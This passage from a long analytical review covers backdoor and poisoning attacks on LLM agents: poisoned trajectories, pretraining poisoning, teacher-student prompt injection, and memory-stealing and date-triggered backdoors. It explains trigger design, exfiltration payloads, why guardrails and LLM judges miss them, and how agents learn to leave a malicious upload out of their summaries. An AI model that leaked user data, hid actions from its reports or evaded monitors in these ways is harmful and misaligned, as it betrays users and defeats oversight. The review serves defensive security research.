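- A backdoored base model, which the attacker publishes and the developer fine-tunes on clean data.
- A poisoned environment, meaning a web page or tool that the attacker controls and that misleads the developer's own agent while it collects trajectories.

They tested all three on two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent works in customer service, talking to a simulated customer and using tools to look up and change shop orders or flight bookings. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on realistic copies of websites. The payload in both was a call to an outside server. On τ-Bench the agent sent the customer's personal details, and on WebArena it sent a description of what the user had asked for. They counted an attack as successful when the agent made the call with the attacker's address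 in it.

The web agent originally could not make such calls, so the researchers added an action for them. Boisvert and colleagues point out that if an agent has no outbound tool, an attacker could choose another payload, such as deleting data or changing permissions.

### Poisoned trajectories

For τ-Bench, the researchers had a large model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, work through retail tasks and kept about 4,000 successful trajectories. They poisoned some of these by adding a trigger worded like a routine privacy notice to a customer's record, then inserting the malicious call after it. For WebArena, they started from a public dataset of about 45,000 examples and hid the trigger in a part of the page human visitors would not see. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the mix of clean and poisoned data. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 leaked data when the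 trigger was present.

| Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

An earlier abstract of the paper reported that poisoning 2% of the trajectories was enough for over 80% leakage. The newer figures support this for WebArena but not for τ-Bench, where 2% had almost no effect. Boisvert and colleagues dropped the percentage from the abstract for their May 2026 conference talk and wrote only of "a small number of demonstrations", but an ethics statement in the paper's appendix still has the old figure.

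The correction makes little practical difference, since an attacker on τ-Bench would need only 20 more examples. A jump from 1% to 97% over such a small interval also suggests that the exact threshold could move from one training run to the next. (Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples sets the threshold is a separate question, which other experiments address.)

The threshold also depends on the model. With 5% of the τ-Bench data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 99.7% of trials on the 7-billion-parameter model but only 47% on the 3-billion-parameter one. The wording of the trigger mattered even more. Triggers made of meaningful text reached a 98.2% success rate, compared with 8.4% for random strings, so searching the training data for gibberish is likely to miss the more effective triggers.

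Boisvert and colleagues stress that the backdoored agents were better at their normal work than the models they started from. On τ-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of tasks before fine-tuning and 35–39% after fine-tuning on poisoned data, so a developer would see a successful training run. However, most of the improvement came from the clean examples. The same model fine-tuned on clean data alone completed 41.7% of tasks, and all the directly poisoned τ-Bench models did somewhat worse than their clean counterparts. A developer would struggle to notice this, because the differences are only a few points, many within the margin of error, and someone who has only the poisoned dataset has no cleanly trained model for comparison.

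A backdoor learned in one domain can also work in another. Agents trained on poisoned retail data leaked data when given airline tasks. With 5% poisoned data, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of triggered airline tasks, and the 3-billion-parameter model in 1%. With 50%, the rates were 98% and 55%. Even thorough testing in the domain an agent's training data came from therefore does not show how the agent will behave in other domains.

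### A base model with the backdoor already in it

To test the second route, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their own backdoored models on clean data, as a developer who had downloaded one might. On τ-Bench, they fine-tuned a retail agent for airline work on up to 5,000 clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and near 100% on WebArena, while the agents got better at their tasks. When they trained only a LoRA adapter on top of the 7-billion-parameter τ-Bench model, the rate was still 100%.

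This agrees with *BadAgent*, probably for the same reason, since the clean examples never contained the trigger. The clean data also matched the task poorly, because only 70 of the τ-Bench examples were airline tasks and the rest came from a general collection of tool-use examples.

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so the researchers tried that too. They used GRPO, in which the model attempts each task several times and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. After GRPO on clean tasks, the agent completed more tasks, but the attack still succeeded about 99.7% of the time.

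Including the trigger in the training tasks might not have helped. The reward in this kind of training usually depends on the final outcome, so an attempt that completes the order scores the same whether or not it leaks the customer's address first. Boisvert and colleagues suggest also grading the intermediate steps, but did not test this.

Poisoned data made up half of the base models' training data for τ-Bench in this experiment and a quarter for WebArena. Those amounts are realistic for a malicious publisher, who can use as much as they like, but the experiment is weaker evidence about a base model whose honest developer picked up a small amount of poisoned data by accident.

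### A student that learns from a misled teacher

The third route exploits a common cost-saving practice and does not require the attacker to supply any data or model. Because human demonstrations are expensive, a developer has a strong model, the teacher, carry out many tasks, then fine-tunes a smaller, cheaper model, the student, on the teacher's trajectories.

Let o be what a normal web page or tool would return, t the trigger, and j a set of injected instructions. The attack works as follows:

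1. The attacker adds t and j to a page or tool, so the teacher receives o† = (o, t, j) instead of o.
2. The teacher follows the injected instructions and makes the malicious call a†. It then finishes the task it was given.
3. The developer keeps the trajectory, because the task was a success.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student on the collected trajectories. The student learns to respond to observations like o† with a†.
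5. Once the student is in use, it comes across the attacker's text again and makes the call.

The effect of a prompt injection ordinarily ends when the harness clears the context. Here, a single injection has a lasting effect because another model learns the behavior in training. Deleting the malicious web page afterwards would not remove the learned behavior, though the attacker would then need to put the trigger somewhere else.

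The attack succeeds only if every step works. Suppose the developer collects N trajectories, a share v of them reach the attacker's page, the teacher follows the page's instructions in a share m of those, and the developer's filter keeps a share k of the resulting examples. The student then trains on N × v × m × k poisoned examples. If the developer collects 50,000 trajectories, 5% of them reach the page, the teacher follows the instructions half the time, and the filter removes nothing, the student trains on 1,250 poisoned examples.

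In Boisvert and colleagues' τ-Bench experiment, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to keep compliance records, and 200 of about 4,000 training examples were poisoned. In their WebArena experiment, a hidden notice instructed AI agents to register their goal before using the site, and 1,242 of about 54,000 examples were poisoned. Models trained on these examples leaked data in 100% of triggered τ-Bench tasks and 91.7% of triggered WebArena tasks.

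But these tests used the same injected text that had misled the teacher, including its explicit instructions. Even before fine-tuning, the models followed that text 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The experiment shows that training can turn an injection that sometimes works into one that almost always does, but not that the student would react to t alone, without j, as it would to the triggers in the first route. This matters for defence because explicit instructions in a web page are easier to search for than an innocent-looking phrase.

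The researchers also set how often the teacher would encounter the injection. It is unknown how many trajectories would reach an attacker's page in a real data collection, or how often a current teacher would then obey the injection. Models differ greatly in how susceptible they are to injection, so a developer who uses a resistant teacher collects fewer poisoned examples.

### Which defences failed

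Boisvert and colleagues first tried to remove poisoned examples before training. The screening tools didn't help, because they flagged poisoned examples about as often as harmless ones, or less often.

A guardrail is a separate model that monitors a finished agent's inputs and actions and stops the task if it finds something dangerous. Neither Meta's LlamaFirewall nor IBM's Granite Guardian reduced the backdoor's 100% success rate in the directly poisoned 7-billion-parameter agent on τ-Bench. On WebArena, they reduced it to 94% and 95%. These tools look for recognisable attacks, but a call that sends customer data to a server can be a normal part of an agent's job. Whether it is malicious depends on what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far.

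The researchers also tested Watch the Weights, which looks for internal model activity that differs from the activity on known normal data. It detected every attack, but it also raised an alarm on 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks, so an operator could not use it to tell attacks from normal work. The false alarms on τ-Bench arose partly because the normal data consisted mostly of general tool use, which made ordinary airline tasks look unusual.

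The results were more mixed when they asked versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether an agent's behaviour was dangerous.

| Judge | WebArena, attacks caught | WebArena, false alarms | τ-Bench, attacks caught | τ-Bench, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

GPT-5 mini was a perfect detector on WebArena and worse than useless on τ-Bench. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater difficulty of recognising an improper data transfer in the middle of a customer-service conversation. However, the judges' instructions for WebArena listed attempts to steal data among the things to look for, while those for τ-Bench did not. Some of the failures on τ-Bench may therefore be due to this omission. The paper's claim that existing safeguards fail is fair for the guardrails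 and Watch the Weights, but too broad for the judges.

### Poison in the pretraining data

In all three routes, the attacker must get close to a particular developer's fine-tuning, but an attack on pretraining requires less access. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, when it learns to predict text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, and the developer may collect it along with billions of others.

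In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), several of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether poison added during pretraining could survive all later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model learned from 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text, to which the researchers had added poisoned documents. These documents made up 0.1% of the text in the main experiments.

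The researchers then turned each model into an agent that writes shell commands, without any further poison:

- Supervised fine-tuning taught it to follow instructions and use the command line, from examples of good answers.
- Preference training showed it pairs of answers and taught it to favour the safer one.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving command-line tasks that a program could check automatically.

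The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command never changes, but the attacker can replace the script at any time, so the damage is not limited to what they planned when they wrote the poisoned documents.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the trigger appears and the assistant replies with the payload. A declaration is a text, such as a forum answer, manual page or software change record, that states the connection between trigger and payload as a fact. Declarations worked far better, and they are harder to filter out because they look more like normal technical text.

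Hu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which they did not test directly. A demonstration may teach a way of replying, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, whereas a declaration may teach something more like knowledge of how a system works. Clean training shows the model how to use a command line but does not contradict that knowledge.

The backdoor was mostly hidden after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. It emerged during supervised fine-tuning, and neither preference training nor reinforcement learning removed it. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the more successful of two triggers, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

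Hu and colleagues calculated these percentages by giving each model every test prompt 32 times and counting the prompt as a success if the payload appeared at least once. They argue that a real agent receives many prompts and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is a reasonable way to measure the danger to a whole population of users, but most other studies measure a single attempt, and by that measure the 92.7% success rate falls to 50.9%.

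They also counted the payload when it appeared in the model's output, without running it. Another language model judged that 94% to 98% of the commands they checked would have worked as written.

### Why a file path worked better than a rare string

One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on computers at that company. A user can activate it by mentioning such a path in a request, so the attacker does not have to do anything. The other was a string of unusual punctuation marks that rarely occurs in normal text, so the attacker would have to place it in something the agent reads. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest results from three training runs. All figures are for declarations at 0.1%, after the last stage of training.

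| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts | Range over three runs | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
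| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

Ordinary words may make much better triggers than strange symbols, and the meaningful triggers in *Malice in Agentland* are further evidence for this. But the two rows for the largest model come from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the difference between them.

The file paths appeared in requests to set something up. In one test prompt, a user asks the agent to prepare a group of servers using a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a sensible response to that request, so the backdoor only has to supply the attacker's address. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking when a file last changed. The researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything from these tasks, so the payload had to replace a completely different command.

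The position of the rare string made little difference. When the researchers put it at a random point in the request instead of in an attached message, the success rate for the largest model was 12.5%, close to the original 10.5%. The mismatch between task and payload is a more likely cause of the low rate. Separating the effect of this mismatch from that of the trigger would require putting the rare string in setup requests and the file path in unrelated tasks.

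The single-attempt figures fit this explanation. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of producing the payload, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%.

The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small group of prompts. The payload never appeared for about nine out of ten prompts, and for the rest it appeared in roughly one attempt in six. Some tasks evidently offer more opportunity to insert the attacker's command than others.

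The model had learned a general rule about the paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was 92.2% for paths that had appeared in the poisoned documents and 92.0% for new ones. An attacker could therefore target a particular company without knowing the layout of its computers.

It is less certain how narrowly the rule applies. On a standard set of 300 harmless command-line requests, the poisoned agents never produced the payload. On the unrelated tasks without the rare string, it appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models without poisoned pretraining data never produced it, with or without a trigger. But none of these tests gave a poisoned model a setup request containing another company's path, which is where a false trigger seems most likely. A backdoor that reacted to every setup request would be much easier to discover.

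Ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all later training, the poisoned agents' first command was correct in 67.2% of tests, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent.

### Larger models and smaller doses

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the average success rate rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. The trend is fairly convincing for the file path, because the lowest success rate at 4 billion parameters was above the highest at 1.7 billion. The ranges for the rare string overlap too much for three runs per size to establish a trend.

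The researchers also trained one model of each size with fewer poisoned documents about the rare string, 50,000 in each case, and these runs do not follow the pattern. The attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The larger models also had more clean text, which diluted the poison, so these runs do not isolate the effect of size. Still, 20.8% is more than twice the best result of any 1.7-billion-parameter model in the main experiment, even though those models were trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents, so chance differences between training runs are evidently large.

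The same problem affects the paper's most striking claim, that the backdoor survives when only 0.0005% of the corpus, or 2,500 documents, is poisoned. This comes from a single run of the largest model with the rare string as the trigger. The payload appeared at least once for 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%) and in about 22 of 32,000 attempts (0.07%). The same model never produced the payload on those tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. But it is tiny, and the 1.4% rate is higher than the 0.8% found with 50,000 poisoned documents, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

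In the abstract, the 92% is for the file path with 0.1% poison, and the 0.0005% is for the rare string. Because both figures appear in the same sentence, readers could get the impression that a few thousand documents are enough for a powerful attack. No run tested the file path on the largest model with 2,500 documents. With 250 documents, the file path never worked on the largest model, and with 2,500 it did not work on the middle-sized model after full training.

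If 2,500 documents make up 0.0005% of the corpus, poisoning 0.1% would also take about half a million documents. An attacker could generate that many with a language model, as Hu and colleagues did, but would then have to get them onto websites from which developers collect text and past the filters that remove spam and duplicates. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work on getting poisoned text into web collections, but in their own experiment they added the documents directly to FineWeb.

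The agents were simple by current standards. The largest had 4 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning used 200 tasks that each required only one response. The tests also covered only a single response, so they do not show whether the backdoor would survive training on long tasks or interfere with the agent's work on them. The payload was one fixed command, and a backdoor that adapts its actions to each computer might be harder to plant this way.

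Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on a smaller selection of high-quality text. Hu and colleagues did not include this stage. It might weaken the backdoor, but if some of the poisoned documents were selected as high-quality text, they would make up a larger share of the data than they did in pretraining.

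## An agent that leaks a user's stored data

The customer-service agents in *Malice in Agentland* leaked personal details from the record they were working on. Many agents also keep notes about their users between conversations, and a backdoored model can send those notes to an attacker. OpenClaw, for example, stores what it learns about its user in plain text files and loads the main ones at the start of every session, according to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026).

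*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) presents a backdoor called Back-Reveal that steals a user's stored data. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a specialist assistant for a particular group, such as people who stream video or care for a relative with Alzheimer's disease. The attacker also runs a server that looks like an ordinary search or documentation service. Victims download the model and connect it to two tools, one that looks up stored information about them and one that fetches material from the internet.

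In one of Zhang and Pei's scenarios, the victim is a streamer who performs behind an animated character and keeps their real identity secret. Over many conversations, the assistant has collected enough personal details for an attacker to identify the streamer.

### One triggered conversation

Another of their examples begins with a user whose video stream keeps stuttering. The user mentions OBS, a program for broadcasting video, and Twitch, a streaming site, and asks for suggestions. The attack then proceeds as follows:

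1. The words "OBS" and "Twitch" appear in the same question, which activates the backdoor.
2. The agent looks up the user's stored information and finds a name, an email address and a city.
3. The agent makes two calls at once. One is a genuine web search about the problem. The other resembles a search but goes to the attacker's server and carries a copy of the user's details.
4. The agent answers the question with useful advice about video settings.

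The user gets the help they asked for and has no reason to look further. Even someone who read the log might miss the theft, because a good assistant often checks what it knows about a user and then searches the web. Zhang and Pei compare the log with a normal agent's and find that the extra request is the only difference. They add that agent programs usually ask for permission to use a search tool as a whole, without showing the user each request, and often shorten the web addresses they display.

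A leak through a program like OpenClaw might leave even fewer signs. The program puts the user's notes into the model's context automatically, so a backdoored model could copy them without looking anything up.

### Why combinations of ordinary words make good triggers

Back-Reveal's triggers consist of one to five words that the target group uses anyway. Let K be the set of trigger words and W(x) the set of words in a question x. The backdoor should activate when

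K ⊆ W(x),

meaning that every trigger word appears somewhere in the question, in any order. For caregivers, one trigger is "caregiver" and "support". For students of AI, another is "gradient" and "homework".

A single rare word is a poor trigger for this attack because hardly anyone would type it. The attacker would have to get it into the conversation, and it would look odd to anyone who saw it. Users would type a single common word too often. *BadNL* (2020), a study of backdoors in text classifiers, found that common trigger words were hard to detect but activated the backdoor by accident.

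Requiring several words at once solves much of this problem. If two words each appeared independently in 1 of every 100 questions, both would appear in only 1 of every 10,000. But words from the same field are not independent. A person who mentions OBS is far more likely than most to mention Twitch, so the combination can be common among the people the attacker wants to reach and rare among everyone else. Zhang and Pei therefore looked for words that are much more frequent in a field's own writing than in general text and that tend to occur together.

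The idea of triggering a backdoor with a combination of words is older than language-model agents. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) joined trigger words with logical rules such as "and", so that an attacker could use frequent words without setting off the backdoor constantly. The training data paired sentences containing only one of the words with normal responses, which taught the model to respond normally unless both appeared. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) scattered the words across different parts of a prompt. *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (2022), which uses a backdoor to prove who owns a model, gives the example trigger "green idea nose", three common words that almost never appear together by chance. Zhang and Pei instead want words that do appear together, because their attack depends on victims typing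 the combination themselves.

Using ordinary words as triggers may also help a backdoor spread from one model to another. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) studied distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, and found that backdoors with more common trigger words transferred better.

Other results are less favourable to ordinary words. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), which used a different method of installing backdoors, got the best balance from short, rare strings, while the word "here" often set off the backdoor by accident. That comparison doesn't consider whether users would ever type the trigger, and the likelihood that they would is the main advantage of ordinary words in Back-Reveal. Ordinary words also don't guarantee secrecy. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*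 (2026) presents a method that used a model's weights to pick out "ledger" from 49,152 candidates; the full trigger was "Quartz ledger:". It is unclear whether the method would work as well on words scattered through a question.

A tester who tried to guess a combination would have little chance. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. But someone who tested a streaming assistant on real streamers' questions would probably set off the backdoor quickly, and could discover it by reading the tool calls. Back-Reveal therefore relies on users judging the model by its answers. (Other researchers have used a date as the trigger for stealing credentials, which a tester can't stumble on in this way.)

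### How often the attack worked

Zhang and Pei installed the backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, all open models. They covered three domains: livestreaming, Alzheimer's care and AI education. For each, they made 50 trigger patterns, ten of each length from one to five words, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 2,500 training samples per pattern. This gave 125,000 triggered samples per domain, and they added normal samples without the trigger words.

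They then gave the models 1,000 triggered questions and 5,000 general ones for each configuration. An attack counted as successful if the model looked up the user's stored information and then sent a request to the attacker's server. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results across models and, for attack success, across domains.

| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate |
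|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

Longer triggers worked better on both measures. Zhang and Pei used triggers of two or three words in the rest of their experiments to balance reliability and stealth.

The success rates may be somewhat too high. The measure checks that the two calls occurred in the right order, but doesn't require the request to contain an accurate copy of the user's details. Zhang and Pei also used no real user data, and the models might do worse with the spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences of actual users.

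The false-trigger rates also come from an easy test. The 5,000 questions were general requests, most of which probably had nothing to do with streaming or Alzheimer's disease. A harder test would use questions from the same field with only some of the trigger words, such as one about OBS that doesn't mention Twitch. The paper does not report this test or make clear whether a single model learned all the patterns for a domain. If one did, the longer patterns would add little precision, because "OBS" alone is one of the example triggers and that model would react to any question about OBS.

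Even if 0.3% of general questions set off the backdoor, a tester who ran 1,000 of them would have about a 95% chance of setting it off at least once, but would see it only in the tool calls.

To check whether the backdoor had damaged the models' general ability, Zhang and Pei used MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored out of 10. Each model's score fell by 0.07 points, or about 0.9%, with the Qwen model going from 7.89 to 7.82. Few users would notice such a small drop, but MT-Bench tests conversation and is weak evidence of how well an agent uses tools. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) installed a related backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. Its score on a general knowledge test changed by less than a percentage point, but its score on the agent benchmark WebShop fell from 55 to 42. Their other three models did slightly better on WebShop than before.

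### How the leak grows over several turns

The first request can only send data the agent already has. But the attacker's server replies with text that the agent treats as a search result. By choosing the topic of that text, the attacker can influence what the agent asks the user next.

In Zhang and Pei's longest example, GPT-5 plays a user whose mother has just been prescribed donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug. The user asks about the drug and about residential care. The server returns accurate information on both, along with remarks that costs depend on location, insurance and family circumstances. The agent gives its advice and asks where the user lives, what insurance the mother has and who looks after her. The user says they live in Portland, the mother has Medicare and a supplementary plan, and a brother lives in another state. The agent sends these details to the attacker.

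In the next round, the agent asks about working hours and the best way to get in touch, and the user gives an email address. The agent then asks about the family's finances and legal documents. A good adviser might ask any of these questions, so the user has little reason to be suspicious. The user doesn't have to repeat the original trigger words, because the agent's own replies contain other words that keep the backdoor active.

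Zhang and Pei estimated how much an attacker could collect this way. They assumed a profile with ten pieces of information, or fields, of which the agent could leak up to two new ones per turn. The chance that a turn succeeds is

p = a × d,

where a is the attack success rate and d is the share of the server's responses that reach the model. For triggers of two or three words, a averaged 97%. The filters they tested on retrieved text let most of the attacker's responses through, and with the stricter of the two setups d was 81%. This makes p about 79%, and the chance that five turns in a row succeed about 30%.

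They estimated that the agent leaks an average of about 7.8 of the ten fields after five turns. They called this an upper bound because it assumes that users always continue the conversation and answer the agent's questions. To relax this assumption, they multiplied p by c, the probability that the user stays engaged and the trigger remains in the context.

The paper's figures are hard to reproduce. The 7.8 fits a calculation that treats every turn as a new attempt, which gives an expected leak of 2 × 5 × p after five turns. But the paper's formula for less cooperative users adds up powers of the success rate, as if the first failed turn ended the attack. The table compares the paper's results with both calculations, using p = 79%.

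| Chance of continuing (c) | Fields leaked, as reported | Every turn a fresh attempt | First failure ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.8 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 5.2 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

All three columns support the conclusion that a willing user gives away more as the conversation goes on, while a reluctant one gives away little. The exact numbers are less certain because they combine separately measured rates with assumptions about users. Zhang and Pei did not count leaked fields over a large set of complete conversations.

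The limit of two fields per turn is also an assumption. In the streaming example, the first lookup returned three fields (a name, an email address and a city). An assistant that has served someone for a year may have far more on file, and a single request could then cause most of the harm.

### What the attack needs

Zhang and Pei ran the attack on invented user profiles with sandboxed tools. Matsuoka calls the work strong evidence that such an attack is feasible, but not that it is common.

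Other researchers have installed data-leaking backdoors with around 100 poisoned examples. Zhang and Pei used 125,000 per domain and did not test how few would have been enough. Needing that many is unlikely to deter a serious attacker, since a language model wrote the examples and training each model took about eight hours on four data-centre graphics processors.

A more important limit is that the agent must be able to both read stored information and send requests to a server the attacker chooses. Zhang and Pei consider this combination common among people who run open-weight models themselves, but say that centrally hosted services with strict lists of approved connections are less exposed. Matsuoka agrees that the combination is realistic but avoidable. Limits on memory access and outbound traffic are therefore obvious controls.

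Keeping file access and network access in separate sessions may not be enough to prevent theft. Dai and colleagues trained agents to steal data in stages. The agent copies the data into its own memory during a session with file access, then sends it out during a later session with network access. Although no session had both kinds of access, the agents completed every stage in 72–95% of triggered trials, depending on the model. The attack relies on a harness that keeps memory between sessions and loads it automatically, as OpenClaw does.

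An agent can also leak its memory without a backdoor. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes an attack that uses carefully written prompts to extract private information from ordinary agents. That attacker must be able to question the agent, whereas with Back-Reveal the victim's own question starts the theft.

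## A malicious tool call that the agent never mentions

Back-Reveal is triggered when the user types certain words, but the coding agent that Pallakonda and colleagues trained in *SilentCall*, published in September 2026, is triggered by the system date. Once the date reaches 2026, the agent still does what the user asks but also uploads the user's credentials to the attacker's storage. Its reply describes only the work the user requested.

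### Two copies of every conversation

The researchers, who work at the company Armada, had language models write about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant does software tasks by running shell commands. They used 3,181 of these for training and kept the rest for testing. Each training conversation became two examples:

- In the benign example, the system message gives a date between 2018 and 2025, and the assistant makes only the calls that the task requires.
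- In the poisoned example, the date is in 2026. The assistant makes one extra call, which uploads the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys). An invented tool result confirms the upload. Everything else is the same.

Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on both benign and poisoned examples. They also trained a benign twin of each model the same way, but only on the benign examples. Any change that the twin shares with the poisoned model probably comes from fine-tuning in general rather than the poison.

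They then gave each model 1,000 new requests twice, once with an earlier year and once with 2026. The results below are for greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token.

| Model | Correct call, earlier year | Attack success, 2026 | False triggers, earlier year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion, benign twin | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
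| 4 billion, poisoned | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| 8 billion, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 billion, benign twin | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 billion, poisoned | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |

None of the poisoned models' replies mentioned the upload. In 96–97% of successful attacks, the model made the malicious call alongside the one the user needed. In the rest, it made only the malicious call, which is easier to notice.

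The low false-trigger rates still correspond to three and six requests out of 1,000, so a tester who ran all 1,000 and read every call would have found both backdoors before they became active.

On 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4%, compared with 56.0% for its twin and 55.5% for the original. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.5%, down from 52.1% for the original, but its twin fell to 44.9%, so the poison did not cause the drop. Scores on individual tests differed more, with the smaller poisoned model 11 points below its twin on a common-sense test and 19 points above it on a coding test. The paper's claim that the attack leaves no trace on benchmarks holds better for the averages than for single tests. Because there was only one twin per size, nobody can tell how much of each difference is chance. A person who downloads the model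 also has no twin to compare it with.

The researchers tested two sizes of one model family with one payload and one trigger, using only synthetic conversations. They counted the calls that the models emitted, and the storage address did not exist. They did not test whether further fine-tuning would remove the backdoor.

### A date as the trigger

Many harnesses write the current date into the system message, so a date trigger reaches every user without any help from the attacker. The attacker can also choose a date far enough ahead for the model to build a good reputation first.

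Language models can use the passage of time as a trigger even when nobody tells them the date. In work summarised by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Price and colleagues (2024) built backdoors that activate when a model reads news headlines from after its training cut-off. Simple classifiers could use the models' internal activity to tell past events from future ones with 90% accuracy.

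The year in a system message is a cruder signal, and a tester can change it. Running ordinary tasks with the date set one, two or five years ahead would have exposed this backdoor on the first or second attempt, if the tester had checked the tool calls. A narrower trigger, such as a single day or a date combined with a particular company's name, would be much harder to find this way.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned to treat any date from 2026 onwards as the trigger or only dates in 2026, because it compared 2026 only with earlier years. The difference would matter to an attacker, since in the second case the theft would stop at the end of 2026.

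### Why the model learns to stay silent

Supervised fine-tuning alone made the models silent about the malicious tool call, although it does not reward concealment. The silence comes from how Pallakonda and colleagues constructed the poisoned examples.

Let x be the request with a 2026 date, u the call the user needs, m the malicious call, o the results of both calls, and r the assistant's reply. Supervised fine-tuning makes the assistant's part of each example more likely. For a short conversation, it increases

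log π(u, m | x) + log π(r | x, u, m, o),

where π is the probability the model assigns. The first term teaches the model to make both calls. The second teaches it how to reply after making them. But r comes from the original conversation, in which m never happened, so it describes only u. After thousands of such examples, the model has learned to give an ordinary summary with the upload sitting in its context.

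By contrast, the original Qwen3 model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies when the researchers placed the same malicious call and its result in its context. This is good evidence that the silence is learned, though it doesn't show that the poisoned examples alone caused it. The benign examples also contain short replies about the user's task, and training on those might make a model less likely to mention other things. Giving the benign twin the same call and result would have tested this, but the researchers report the comparison only for the original model.

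A reply counted as mentioning the upload if it contained a distinctive part of the payload and a check by hand confirmed the match. This search could miss a vague remark such as "I also backed up your settings". By this measure, fewer than 0.4% of replies mentioned the upload, even at settings that made the model's choices much more random.

An attacker doesn't need to write any deceptive sentences. If they insert a malicious tool call into a record of honest work and leave the summary unchanged, the summary becomes false by omission.

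### Reinforcement learning added little

In *Sleeper Cell*, an earlier paper from March 2026, the same group (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues) argued that a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning would often announce the theft or commit it on the wrong date. They therefore added a second stage of training with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Boisvert and colleagues had used on clean tasks.

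The reward multiplied several scores together, so one failure could reduce it to zero. The model received no reward if it made the malicious call before 2026, left it out in 2026, or used a tell-tale word in its reply or its reasoning. A length penalty discouraged it from hiding the attack in long reasoning.

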